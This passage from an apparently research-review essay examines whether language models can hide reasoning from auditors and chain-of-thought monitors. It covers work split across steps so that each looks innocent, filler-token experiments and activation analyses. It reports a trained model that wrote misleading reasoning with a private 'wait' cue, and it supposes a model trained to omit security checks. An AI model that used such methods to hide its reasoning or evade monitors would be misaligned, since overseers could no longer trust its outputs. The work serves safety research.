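equals 1, where ⊕ means adding and keeping only the remainder after division by 2. An auditor reads the first three bits as 1, 0 and 1. If the fourth is 0, there are two ones and the parity is 0. If the fourth is 1, there are three ones and the parity is 1. When each bit is an independent fair coin toss, any three of them leave the chance of either result at exactly one half, but all four together settle it.

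So an auditor can find the parity by reading all four bits and adding them up, but not by reading them one at a time, or even three at a time. In practice, it is harder to know which steps belong together. A run of 1,000 steps contains about 41 billion groups of four, but an auditor who suspects a parity doesn't have to try them all. Each logged run with a known outcome gives one linear equation about which steps count, and slightly more than 1,000 runs are usually enough to identify those steps. Errors in the logs would make this much harder, and a real plan might not have such a simple form.

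An auditor can also change a bit instead of reading it. Flipping any one of the four bits flips their parity and changes the model's action, so changing a single step can reveal its role in the decision even though reading that step cannot. Before the model can act, some forward pass must also take in all four bits and compute the result. Analyzing that pass might find the decision, though not the reasons for it. The model could avoid combining the bits in one pass only by dividing the action too, for example into several tool calls that do harm only in combination.

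Changing one part of a model at a time can also miss an effect that several parts produce together. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and studied how they chose the rhyme for the second. They used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another to test their effect. In Gemma 3 27B, they replaced the residual stream at the line break with one from a prompt that had a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, the model switched to the other rhyme in 63% of runs. Replacing the output of any single attention head at the line break had no measurable effect. Ma and Rui then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyme word. Replacing the top one, two or three together still did almost nothing, but replacing the top five switched the rhyme in 46% of runs.

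These heads seem to combine more like votes than like the bits of a parity. When one changes, the others still carry the original rhyme and outweigh it. Looking at a single head would be informative here, since three of the five attend almost entirely to the rhyme word. An auditor who only changes one part at a time can therefore miss a vote, just as one who only reads individual parts can miss a parity. The percentages come from just five pairs of prompts. All five heads also work at the same token, so the experiment shows a computation divided among components, not among successive steps.

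### How much of a model auditors can expect to understand

The argument assumes that auditors examine each part separately. They don't have to, but they may understand too little of a model to do much better. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he no longer expects the field to provide highly reliable safeguards against systems far more capable than people. He cites gaps in current tools and the difficulty of proving that a model contains no mechanism for deception, since nobody knows whether that would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%. Nanda describes models as a mixture of clean structure and a "long tail" of odd heuristics and special cases. He guesses that deception would belong to the clean part, but isn't sure.

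In the discussion of the post, one participant proposed that people who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid the problem by running only the part they understood. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the small pieces of a model that they address. A further reply in effect applied the division argument to a model's components, objecting that even at 99.9%, nobody knows what might emerge from "combining many things that individually make sense".

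Nanda still recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several, because an imperfect check helps if it fails in different cases from the others. In December 2025 he described his team's move away from complete reverse engineering in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. If other teams do the same, auditors will keep examining selected parts of models. They can choose parts that belong together, as Ma and Rui did with their five heads.

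### What would teach a model to divide its work

A model acquires a way of computing only if training favours it. In pre-training, the model predicts every token of an existing text from the tokens before it. The loss at each position measures how little probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training changes the weights to reduce the total loss. Through attention, the model's predictions at later positions use what it computed at earlier ones, so the later losses also depend on those earlier computations.

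Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit by imagining that the model has a separate copy of its weights, θᵢ, at each position i. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, the total training signal is

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms with j = i improve the model's prediction at position i. The terms with j > i train the computation at position i to help later predictions, even if it doesn't help the current one. Ordinary training therefore rewards a model for dividing work among positions within a sequence.

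The training gradient passes through activations but not through tokens. In pre-training, the tokens come from existing text, so nothing the model computes at position 10 can change the token at position 11. When the model writes its own text, sampling selects a discrete vocabulary entry, and the gradient can't pass through that choice. Pre-training can therefore teach a model to leave useful activations for later positions, but it doesn't reward choosing a token because a later forward pass could use it. During pre-training, the model can learn to write out intermediate steps only by imitating text that contains them.

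Reinforcement learning supplies the missing signal. The model writes a complete answer, a grader assigns a reward R, and the simplest form of the method changes the weights in the direction

R × Σₜ ∇ log p(tokenₜ | everything before it).

This makes every token in a well-rewarded run more likely, without sending a gradient through the choice of token. Every token in a run gets the same reward R, even if it contributed nothing, but over many runs the tokens that help later steps are reinforced more on average. A model could therefore learn to store results in its text, and the formula doesn't require that people be able to read them.

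Rewarding correct answers gives the model no reason to make each part of a concealed plan look innocent. A monitor that penalised suspicious steps one at a time could give it one, because the highest-scoring runs would be those that earned the reward without any single step looking suspicious. Penalties for whole runs would not specifically encourage the model to divide a plan among steps, although they might encourage other kinds of concealment.

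A strict parity would be hard to learn this way. If three of its four pieces are in place and the fourth is random, the outcome is still no better than chance, so the model gets no more reward than it would with none of them. The same property makes a parity hard for an auditor to detect. Training should more easily find divisions in which each piece improves the result a little, but each piece then also gives an auditor some evidence.

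### Whether models prepare for later tokens

Wu and colleagues tested how much models use the training signal from later losses. They distinguish two explanations for activations that are useful later. In "pre-caching", the model computes something for future use that does not help with the current token. In "breadcrumbs", it computes only what the current token needs, and the same information is also useful at later positions. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position cannot adjust the computation at earlier positions. These models can still read earlier activations, but training does not teach them to prepare those activations for later use.

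In their artificial task, a small two-layer model received a random number xₙ and a switch at each position. It had to output xₙ when the switch was off and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it was on. The efficient strategy is to compute sin(10xₙ) as soon as xₙ arrives, although the current output never needs it. Models with ordinary training did this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about nine in ten of the stored values would never be used. Their error in that condition was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

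The effect was much smaller in natural language. A 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not read earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explained most of what models of this size do. The gap grew with scale in a family of models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, though the researchers continued training existing models in this case instead of training from scratch. In a separate multiplication test, padding the numbers with zeros helped an ordinary model and hurt a myopic one, which suggests that models learn from later losses to compute at the padded positions.

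These models are small by 2026 standards, and later work has partly revised the findings. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) repeated the comparison with tiny models trained on children's stories and found a much larger gap, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. Because the data and models differ, this gap can't be compared directly with the one for GPT-2. The researchers could read simple grammar about equally well from the activations of both kinds of model, so it did not depend on preparation. Preparation did contribute to a feature that tracked how far into the story the text was.

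Rofin and colleagues give another reason a feature can appear where it looks useless. A model applies the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it helps at one position will also appear at others. A feature with no immediate use is therefore weak evidence that a model is preparing for anything.

Gemma 2 2B was too expensive to retrain, so the researchers removed one feature at a time and measured the ratio of its effect on all later predictions to its effect on the next one. Features with unusually high or low ratios often related to code or other formal structure. The researchers then looked for the directions in the activations that best predicted tokens up to five places further ahead. Those directions overlapped less with the features that mainly affected later predictions, the opposite of what one would expect if the model were storing plans there. Being able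 to read a future token from an activation does not show that the model prepared it.

Ma and Rui similarly found that a model can contain information it doesn't use. In the largest model of each of three families, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, but only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B kept using the rhyme word itself, and patching the line break had almost no effect on them. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that how far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. Models trained on strings from an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a graph encoded information about much later ones.

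A definition of planning can limit the search to single parts of a model. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning if one feature at one position both encodes a future token and influences whether the model writes it. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking breadcrumbs for plans. But if several features jointly determined the future token and none encoded it alone, the model would not count as planning.

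### Why a long plan should have to pass through the text

The main reply to the division argument is in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), by Tomek Korbak and a large group of colleagues from AI companies, universities and research institutes. They argue that a model must use its chain of thought as working memory when a task needs more successive operations than its opaque serial depth allows. If a harmful plan is that hard to work out, some of the reasoning must appear in text that a monitor can read. They call this opportunity for monitoring fragile because new training methods or model designs could remove it.

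Their reply implies a limit on what a model can hide by dividing its work, since spreading the work over positions in the cache adds hardly any depth. The search in Soares's story is probably too long for a present-day transformer to do between written tokens, so the model would have to write much of it out. It wouldn't have to write it plainly, though, and someone who read the text might still see only a scheduling problem unless the text also showed what the nodes stood for.

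Experiments from 2025 suggest that when models need written reasoning to do a task, they usually express it plainly. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and separately METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave models tasks of this kind. In both cases the text generally revealed what the models were doing, and the models that Emmons and colleagues tested needed substantial help to evade a monitor. These results apply to the models and tasks of that year, and more capable models may need written reasoning only for harder tasks.

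The reply does not cover short decisions. A model may need only a few operations to leave a warning out of a report or to give a false answer to a yes-or-no question. Gemma's choice of a rhyme at the line break is a harmless example of a decision a model makes and uses without writing it down.

The reply also doesn't cover stored habits. Suppose training has taught a model to omit a security check whenever it writes payment software for a certain company. Finding this rule may have taken an enormous amount of computation, but that happened during training, and the rule is now stored in the weights. To follow it, the model only has to recognise the company and the kind of software. Several such habits could produce a long course of action without long deliberation, if the result of each one triggered the next. But habits cover only the kinds of situation that training prepared the model for.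 If its overseers did something unexpected, the model would have to work out a new response, and if that took a long enough chain of reasoning, the reasoning would again have to pass through the text.

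## Behavioural experiments with meaningless tokens

To test whether a model can compute while processing meaningless text, researchers compare its accuracy with and without filler tokens between the question and the answer. They forbid the model to write any reasoning in either case. The same run of filler follows every question, so it cannot contain a hint about any particular answer. If accuracy is higher with the filler, the extra tokens have helped the model in some way.

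### The design of a filler test

A typical prompt begins with an instruction to reply with only the answer. Several solved examples follow, each with a question, the filler and the correct answer. Researchers call a prompt with ten examples "ten-shot" and a prompt with none "zero-shot". The prompt ends with the real question, the filler and the word "Answer:". The filler comes after the question because computation at filler tokens placed before it could not use the question. Researchers usually supply the filler themselves before the model produces its first token. They call this prefilling. The baseline prompt leaves the filler out of both the examples and the final question.

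Many models reason in writing even when told not to, especially on hard problems. Researchers discard those answers, which leaves mostly easier problems and raises the score whether or not filler helps. Prefilling the reply with "Answer:" prevents this because the model has to start on the answer at once. Some companies don't let users prefill replies, so results for their models are less reliable.

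### From no benefit to a trained one

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter assistant at Anthropic. On eight multiple-choice tests, they replaced the model's chain of thought with strings of "..." tokens, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains of thought the model had written for the same question. Accuracy did not rise at any length, and on some tests it fell slightly as the filler grew. In the same year, Kshitij Sachan reported in *llms are mostly not helped by filler tokens* that commercial models generally did not benefit either.

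Filler had little chance to help on the eight tests. On seven of them, even written reasoning changed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Written reasoning helped a lot only on a set of algebra word problems, where it raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. Such problems often need steps that depend on one another, which filler supports least.

Pfau and colleagues chose a problem better suited to filler, the 3SUM puzzle, in which a model can check many pairs of items at the same time. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on ten million puzzles. On lists of 12 three-digit items, it reached 100% accuracy with filler dots. The version without dots reached 66%, which is close to guessing, even though it trained for five times as long. On lists of six items, the model could learn the task with or without dots.

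The dots helped only after unusual training. In half of the training examples, Pfau and colleagues replaced the dots with written sums of the pairs, always in the same order. None of these sums depended on another, so the model could later compute each one at a dot. When they trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 items, no better than without filler. When they used demonstrations closer to human reasoning, in which later steps depended on earlier ones, the model did not learn to use the dots in eight of nine training runs.

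Pfau and colleagues concluded that large models might learn to use filler tokens if ordinary text contained both enough problems that split into parallel pieces and enough demonstrations of how to split them.

### Frontier models and chains of facts

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published tests in December 2025 and January 2026 in which recent models did use filler, apparently without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises his results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all benefited, and accuracy rose smoothly as the filler got longer. On "three-hop" questions, which require looking up three facts in sequence, each depending on the one before, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. Greenblatt also found that repeating the question could work as filler.

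A model can sometimes answer a question about a chain of real facts without following the chain. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer correctly because it has often seen her name near "United States", or because it guesses a common answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), by Balesni, Korbak and Evans, rules out such shortcuts by teaching models invented facts. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. A good score on real facts may therefore overstate how well a model combines facts in general. But shortcuts are available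 with or without filler, so they explain Gemini's 18% better than its rise to 34%.

Brauer and colleagues reduced the risk of shortcuts in their own tests of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task adds a random two-digit number to a fact, and the researchers first checked that the model could state the fact. Another task defines variables with nonsense names, so there is nothing to look up. For example, if bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring irrelevant variables. They also tested Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, and prefilled an empty reasoning section to stop it from doing so.

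| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one fact ("the age at which Mozart died plus 93") | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add the atomic numbers of two elements | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 48% |
| Give one letter of a capital city's or element's name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Solve the equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
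| | Kimi K2 (easier version) | 18% | 36% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

For Kimi K2.5, the last column shows the best of several filler conditions, which slightly overstates the gains. The smallest gain in the table, DeepSeek V3's on sums of two atomic numbers, is a net figure. Counting filler turned 135 of the model's 1,500 answers from wrong to right, but it also turned some from right to wrong.

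Dots, counting numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well on the one-fact task, but scrambling the numbers or letters lowered accuracy by about ten points. Longer filler helped more up to a point, then the benefit levelled off and declined. Model size alone does not explain which models benefit, since a 480-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model improved from 43% to 47% on the letter task and not at all on addition.

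A model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5 examples with filler, told it not to reason in words and let it generate the whole reply. In 1,300 attempts at the equations, it followed the format 71% of the time. In most of the others it answered immediately, and it reasoned openly in only 1%. Among the 927 attempts that followed the format, accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. The researchers had to show the model what to write, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether it would choose to write filler without examples.

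### Thirteen models and 17 kinds of filler

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, looked at how far the effect varies. They used three tasks of 1,000 problems each:

- multiplying two four-digit numbers;
- working out a nested expression in the style of ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, but with five to seven operations, where % gives the remainder after division;
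- counting the variables in a short piece of code.

The comparison of all 13 models covers only the first two tasks, because most of the models already scored near the maximum on the counting task. Each model saw ten examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without filler and then with it. An asterisk marks models that don't allow prefilling.

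| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 → 12.6 | 31.5 → 35.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
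| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0 | 99.3 → 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 → 91.7 | 65.7 → 72.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |

Changes of two or three points may be due to chance. The paper describes its margins of error as 95% confidence intervals, but their size matches one standard error, so they should be about twice as wide. Even so, the gains of about ten points for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash are too large to dismiss as chance. GLM-5 and both Qwen models show no clear benefit on either task.

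The 30-point jump for Opus 4.6 is probably an artefact. When Baherwani and colleagues asked it to write counting filler, it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its replies, so its score comes from the remaining 10% or so. Opus 4.5 shows how much this can affect a score. Without prefilling, it reasoned openly in about 61% of replies and got 67.4% of the others right. When prefilling stopped the open reasoning, its accuracy was 57–58%. Baherwani and colleagues report a largest improvement of 13 points in their study, but the largest in this table among models that allow prefilling is 11.2 points.

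GPT-5.5 scored almost perfectly without filler or written working, though it also doesn't allow prefilling. These problems are too easy to show whether filler helps it. Filler experiments measure only the extra help from meaningless tokens, and a model may do a good deal of unwritten work without them.

The kind of filler mattered too. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including prime numbers, digits of pi, animal names, US states, the word "pause" and random tokens. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, random numbers and digits of pi lowered accuracy in zero-shot prompts but raised it in ten-shot prompts, while the kinds that helped most in zero-shot prompts lowered accuracy in ten-shot prompts. Averaged over all 17 kinds, 100 filler tokens raised accuracy by only 0.9 points in zero-shot prompts and 0.8 points in ten-shot prompts. Every kind of filler helped the same model count variables,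 but none helped it with nested arithmetic, where it rarely got the answer right anyway.

Almost every kind of filler helped Opus 4.5, counting numbers most of all, and none hurt it. Qwen3.5-397B was extremely sensitive to filler. In ten-shot multiplication, a list of animals or fruits cut its accuracy from 90.6% to nearly zero because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. The drop therefore has little to do with computation at the filler tokens. (The baseline differs from the one in the table because the researchers ran this test on their own machines, which shows how much the way a model is run can affect the score.)

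In further tests with Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" after the question raised multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with only 1.6 points when the repetitions came before the question. Removing the sentence in the instructions that mentioned filler made no difference, so the model was not just following a hint. When the model wrote the pauses itself, accuracy rose by 10.2 points.

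### A condition that the output does not mention

Baherwani and colleagues also asked whether filler could help a model pursue a second goal alongside its visible task, which was again to multiply four-digit numbers. They instructed the model in the system prompt to write "N/A" instead of the product x whenever x met a certain condition. From easiest to hardest, the conditions were that x be odd, that x leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and that 4x leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The model had to check the condition before giving any part of the answer, and nothing in its output showed the check.

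| Condition on the product x | Opus 4.5, without → with filler | Qwen3-235B, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| x is odd | 33.5% → 44.5% | 0% → 98.8% |
| x leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 8.7% → 10.0% | 0% → 39.0% |
| 4x leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7 | 0.3% → 1.2% | 0% → 0% |

The percentages show how often the model wrote "N/A" when it should have. Opus 4.5 improved clearly only on the easiest condition, and its accuracy on the other multiplications did not fall. Qwen3-235B improved far more, but with the odd-number rule its accuracy on the other multiplications fell from 69.4% to 52.1%. Baherwani and colleagues think it found a shortcut for the condition that made its multiplication worse.

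The successful check is very simple and can be done by a shortcut. A product is odd only when both factors are odd, so it is enough to look at the factors' final digits, without multiplying. Only about a quarter of the products are odd, so the result for Opus 4.5 is based on roughly 250 problems.

The researchers also stated the condition in the instructions, so it was hidden only from an observer who saw nothing but the model's output, and even that observer would see the "N/A". Baherwani and colleagues say the experiment demonstrates a capability in an artificial setting, and they do not claim that filler would get past a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

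### Attempts to train the use of filler

If filler helps some models without training, training might increase the benefit. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-235B, which benefited little from filler before training. They trained it with reinforcement learning on multiplication and nested arithmetic, rewarding each exactly correct answer. They let the model choose its own filler and told it that it might reason in code through which tokens it chose and how it ordered them.

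On multiplication, the model developed a strong preference for colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie) as filler after about 30 training steps. But the filler did little to improve its answers. On 10,000 problems after training, it got 73.19% right without filler, 73.62% with random numbers supplied by the researchers and 73.30% with random numbers it wrote itself. Chance could easily explain these differences.

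Training raised zero-shot multiplication accuracy without filler from 42.0% to 66.5%. The model seems to have learned to multiply better in general, but not to make special use of the filler. Training could in principle have taught it to do so. Baherwani and colleagues applied the reward only to the answer tokens, but the gradient from those tokens also passed back through the activations at the filler positions. They do not identify a cause for the failure. A likely cause is that a single right-or-wrong reward gives the model very little information about which intermediate result to compute at which filler token. Pfau and colleagues had the same problem when they trained their small model on dots alone.

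Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given outputs, failed for a clearer reason. The researchers collected filler sequences and answers from Opus 4.5 and trained Qwen3-235B to reproduce them. They varied the filler, the part of the output to imitate and the problems. In every version, Qwen3-235B learned to write the filler and got better at the problems, but it did just as well when it left the filler out. Whatever Opus 4.5 computes at those tokens happens in its activations, so a copy of the tokens doesn't include it.

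In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to use ordinary sentences about one question as filler while working on another. They gave Qwen3-235B two maths questions in one prompt and rewarded it for answering the second. A monitor, GPT-4o, lowered the reward if the reasoning about the first question contained anything relevant to the second. The model wrote empty text for the first question and still answered the second correctly 96.5% of the time. Deleting the empty text lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy, so the text served as a cue whose content didn't matter.

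One reward did produce a private signal in readable text. The researchers rewarded the model for answering correctly while writing reasoning that would mislead an untrained copy. The model learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" and continue with false reasoning. The trained model used the word to find the earlier answer, while the untrained copy followed the false reasoning.

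These negative results come from one model, and developers may have reasons to try harder to make filler useful. Hardware can process supplied filler in parallel, while a written chain of thought must be generated one token at a time, so answers that rely on filler could be cheaper to produce. Competitors would also find it harder to train their own models on reasoning that never appears in the text.

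### What a rise in accuracy can mean

If accuracy rises when only the filler changes, the filler caused the rise, but the model may not have worked on the question at the filler tokens. Adding a hundred tokens also changes the prompt's format, which may put the model into a different style of answering, as the lists of fruits did to Qwen3.5-397B. It puts the answer much further from the question. And because attention weights must add up to one, the new tokens take weight away from others, which might help if the model had been attending to something distracting.

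Some large models, including DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, pass each token through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, and filler may also affect which ones are used. In 2023, a commenter on *llms are mostly not helped by filler tokens* speculated that odd-looking filler might cause GPT-4 to send a hard question to a better-suited sub-network.

Some of these explanations fit the results so far badly. Brauer and colleagues used the same arrangement of examples in every condition, yet accuracy depended on the length of the filler and on whether it was scrambled, which a simple change of format should not produce. Filler placed before the question fails to help, as we would expect if the model uses the tokens to work on the question, but also if distance between question and answer helps. Work on the question cannot explain the gain in at least one setting, zero-shot multiplication,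 because the gain remained when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them. Different models and tasks may well benefit for different reasons, and accuracy scores alone cannot distinguish between those reasons.

The tasks are also very different from concealed planning. All have short answers, and most are arithmetic or factual questions. The equations need four operations in a row, and DeepSeek V3 already solved 31% of them without filler. More filler would not allow much longer chains of operations, because it adds almost no serial depth. Baherwani and colleagues note that the gains from filler are small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems.

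A monitor could easily spot a hundred dots before an answer. Padding in ordinary prose would be harder to notice, and Pfau and colleagues argue that any text can serve as filler if it takes little computation to produce and comes before something more demanding. Greenblatt's repeated questions are one example of such filler. Baherwani and colleagues did not test ordinary reasoning text as filler but suggest it as a natural next experiment.

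## What internal measurements find at meaningless tokens

Accuracy scores can't show whether a model works on a question while it processes filler, but its activations might. Brauer and colleagues examined the activations of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose weights are public. In one example, the model is asked to add the atomic numbers of iridium (77) and bromine (35), and it gives the correct answer, 112, only with filler. None of these numbers appears in the question or the filler, so if 77 and 35 turn up in the activations at the filler positions, the model must have worked them out itself.

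A number is decodable if some method can read it from the activations. The model causally uses the number if changing it changes what the model does. To explain the computation fully, a researcher would also need to know which components produce the number, how the model combines it with other numbers, and how much of the gain in accuracy depends on it.

Models can hold information that they don't use, such as the upcoming rhyme that Ma and Rui decoded at the line break in Qwen3-32B.

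### A route through the filler

The answer position is the last position in the prompt, where the model computes the probabilities for its answer. Brauer and colleagues measured what share of the attention from this position goes to each part of the prompt. They tested DeepSeek V3 on the simpler one-fact task ("the age at which Mozart died plus 93"), with 100 questions in each condition.

The instructions and solved examples received 70–90% of the attention with or without filler, but the filler changed how the model divided the rest. Without filler, the question's share peaked at 15.8%, at layer 40. Adding filler reduced that share to 3–4%, while the filler itself received 13% with ten dots and 18% with 100. In the middle layers, 5–12% of the attention from the dots went to the question, and at layer 40, 19–23% of the attention from later dots went to earlier ones.

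The researchers describe this as a relay from the question through the filler to the answer. It mostly replaces the direct route, though 3–4% of the attention still goes straight to the question. However, attention weights show how much one position draws from another, but not what information it draws. Attention heads sometimes put weight on uninformative tokens when there is nothing useful to retrieve, and a row of dots gives them many more such tokens. To rule out this explanation, researchers have to examine what the activations at the dots contain.

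### Reading numbers with the logit lens

A network normally converts the residual stream into vocabulary scores only after its last layer. The logit lens applies that conversion to an earlier layer. If x(i, ℓ) is the residual stream at position i after layer ℓ, the lens computes

logits(i, ℓ) = W_U · Norm( x(i, ℓ) ),

where Norm is the network's final normalisation step and W_U is a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry. Each score measures how strongly the stream points in the direction that would make the model output that token. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer from the model-sharing platform, calls this the simplest way to inspect an intermediate layer. It works because every layer adds to the same stream, so a later layer often represents a concept in roughly the direction that the output step uses. In early layers this often fails.

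*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) applied the logit lens to a model trained to solve 3SUM with filler. Brauer and colleagues later applied it to much larger models not specially trained with filler. At every layer and position, they took the highest-scoring number and checked whether it matched the correct intermediate value. The table gives the best layer and position for each value in DeepSeek V3, based on the 244 two-fact questions out of 1,000 that the model answered correctly with ten dots.

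| Value | Best position | Best layer | Share of questions with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number (such as 77) | The label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number (such as 35) | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum (such as 112) | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The two atomic numbers appear in almost the same layer but at different positions, and the sum appears several layers higher at a later position. This order fits a single forward pass, because the answer position at layer 59 can read anything that earlier positions computed in lower layers. The best position for the first number is a label rather than a dot, but the label is identical in every prompt and contains as little information about the question as a dot does.

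Some of this also happens without filler. The sum is again the strongest reading at the answer position when the model answers correctly, but the two atomic numbers are fainter and share the same few positions. The filler seems to let the model represent the numbers at separate positions. The test is also lenient because it ranks only number tokens, so a value can be the top number at some position and still rank below many words.

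The researchers compressed the models to about 4 bits per weight to fit them on their machines. Compression did not produce these results, since an 8-bit copy of DeepSeek V3 gave nearly the same ones. A newer readout, the Jacobian lens, also gave nearly the same results. It had the same best layers and positions as the logit lens and came within two percentage points of it.

The researchers also used the lens to compare filler with a written chain of thought on the system of equations, where the model might have to get from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and then 129. They ran DeepSeek V3 on 500 problems in each of three conditions. Without filler, the values appeared at the answer position in order from lower to higher layers. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The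 dots therefore seem to give the model more room for its ordinary single-pass computation, as the theory of filler tokens predicts, rather than replace written steps. The researchers compared averaged plots by eye for one task, and they do not present the comparison as proof that the two methods differ.

### Moving the cache from one question to another

Activation patching can test whether a model uses what the lens reads. In an example from *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the model has to complete "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" with "linguist". The researchers save the activations from this source prompt, run the model on a destination prompt with a different subject, and replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If this makes the model more likely to answer "linguist", that activation helped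 determine the answer. The patch worked at the subject's position in early layers and at the final token in late layers, so the information had moved to the final token by the late layers.

Brauer and colleagues patched the KV cache instead, because later positions can get information from the filler only through its keys and values. For the one-fact task, they paired questions that add the same number to different facts. For example, the target question might ask for the age at which Mozart died plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128), and the donor question for the age at which Elizabeth I died plus 93 (69 + 93 = 162). They ran DeepSeek V3 on both and copied the donor's keys and values at the filler positions into the target's cache at every layer. The model then computed its answer with a cache that combined the Mozart question with the filler from the Elizabeth question.

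Across 500 pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidates for the next token. It reached rank 1 in 13% of pairs, so the model gave the donor's answer. This share was 22% among pairs where the model had answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly.

Damage to the cache alone would not favour one particular number, so the filler must hold information about its own question that the model uses. But rank 11 may still mean a very small probability. In 87% of pairs the model did not switch, probably because it could still read the original question and work out the fact without the filler.

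Numbers the model calculated from the prompt behaved the same way. The researchers paired 409 systems of equations that used the same arithmetic but differed in the middle value, such as the 79 above. After the transplant, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The model changed its answer in 34.7% of pairs but gave the donor's answer in only 6.4%, so when the transplant changed the answer, it usually disrupted the calculation without replacing it with the donor's.

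In the two-fact task, the researchers tested whether the positions picked out by the lens were the ones that mattered. For example, the target sum might be iridium plus bromine (77 + 35) and the donor sum tin plus bromine (50 + 35). Only the first number differs, so any rise in the rank of 85 must come from the information about tin. The 50-dot version had 53 filler positions, including the label. The researchers marked a position if, at some layer, the lens's top number there matched the value in question in more than 15% of examples. They then transplanted the marked positions and the rest separately.

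| Number that differs | Positions copied from the donor | Places that the donor's answer rose | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| | The 12 marked ones | 65 | 4.4% |
| | The other 41 | 12 | 0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| | The 16 marked ones | 49 | 1.1% |
| | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

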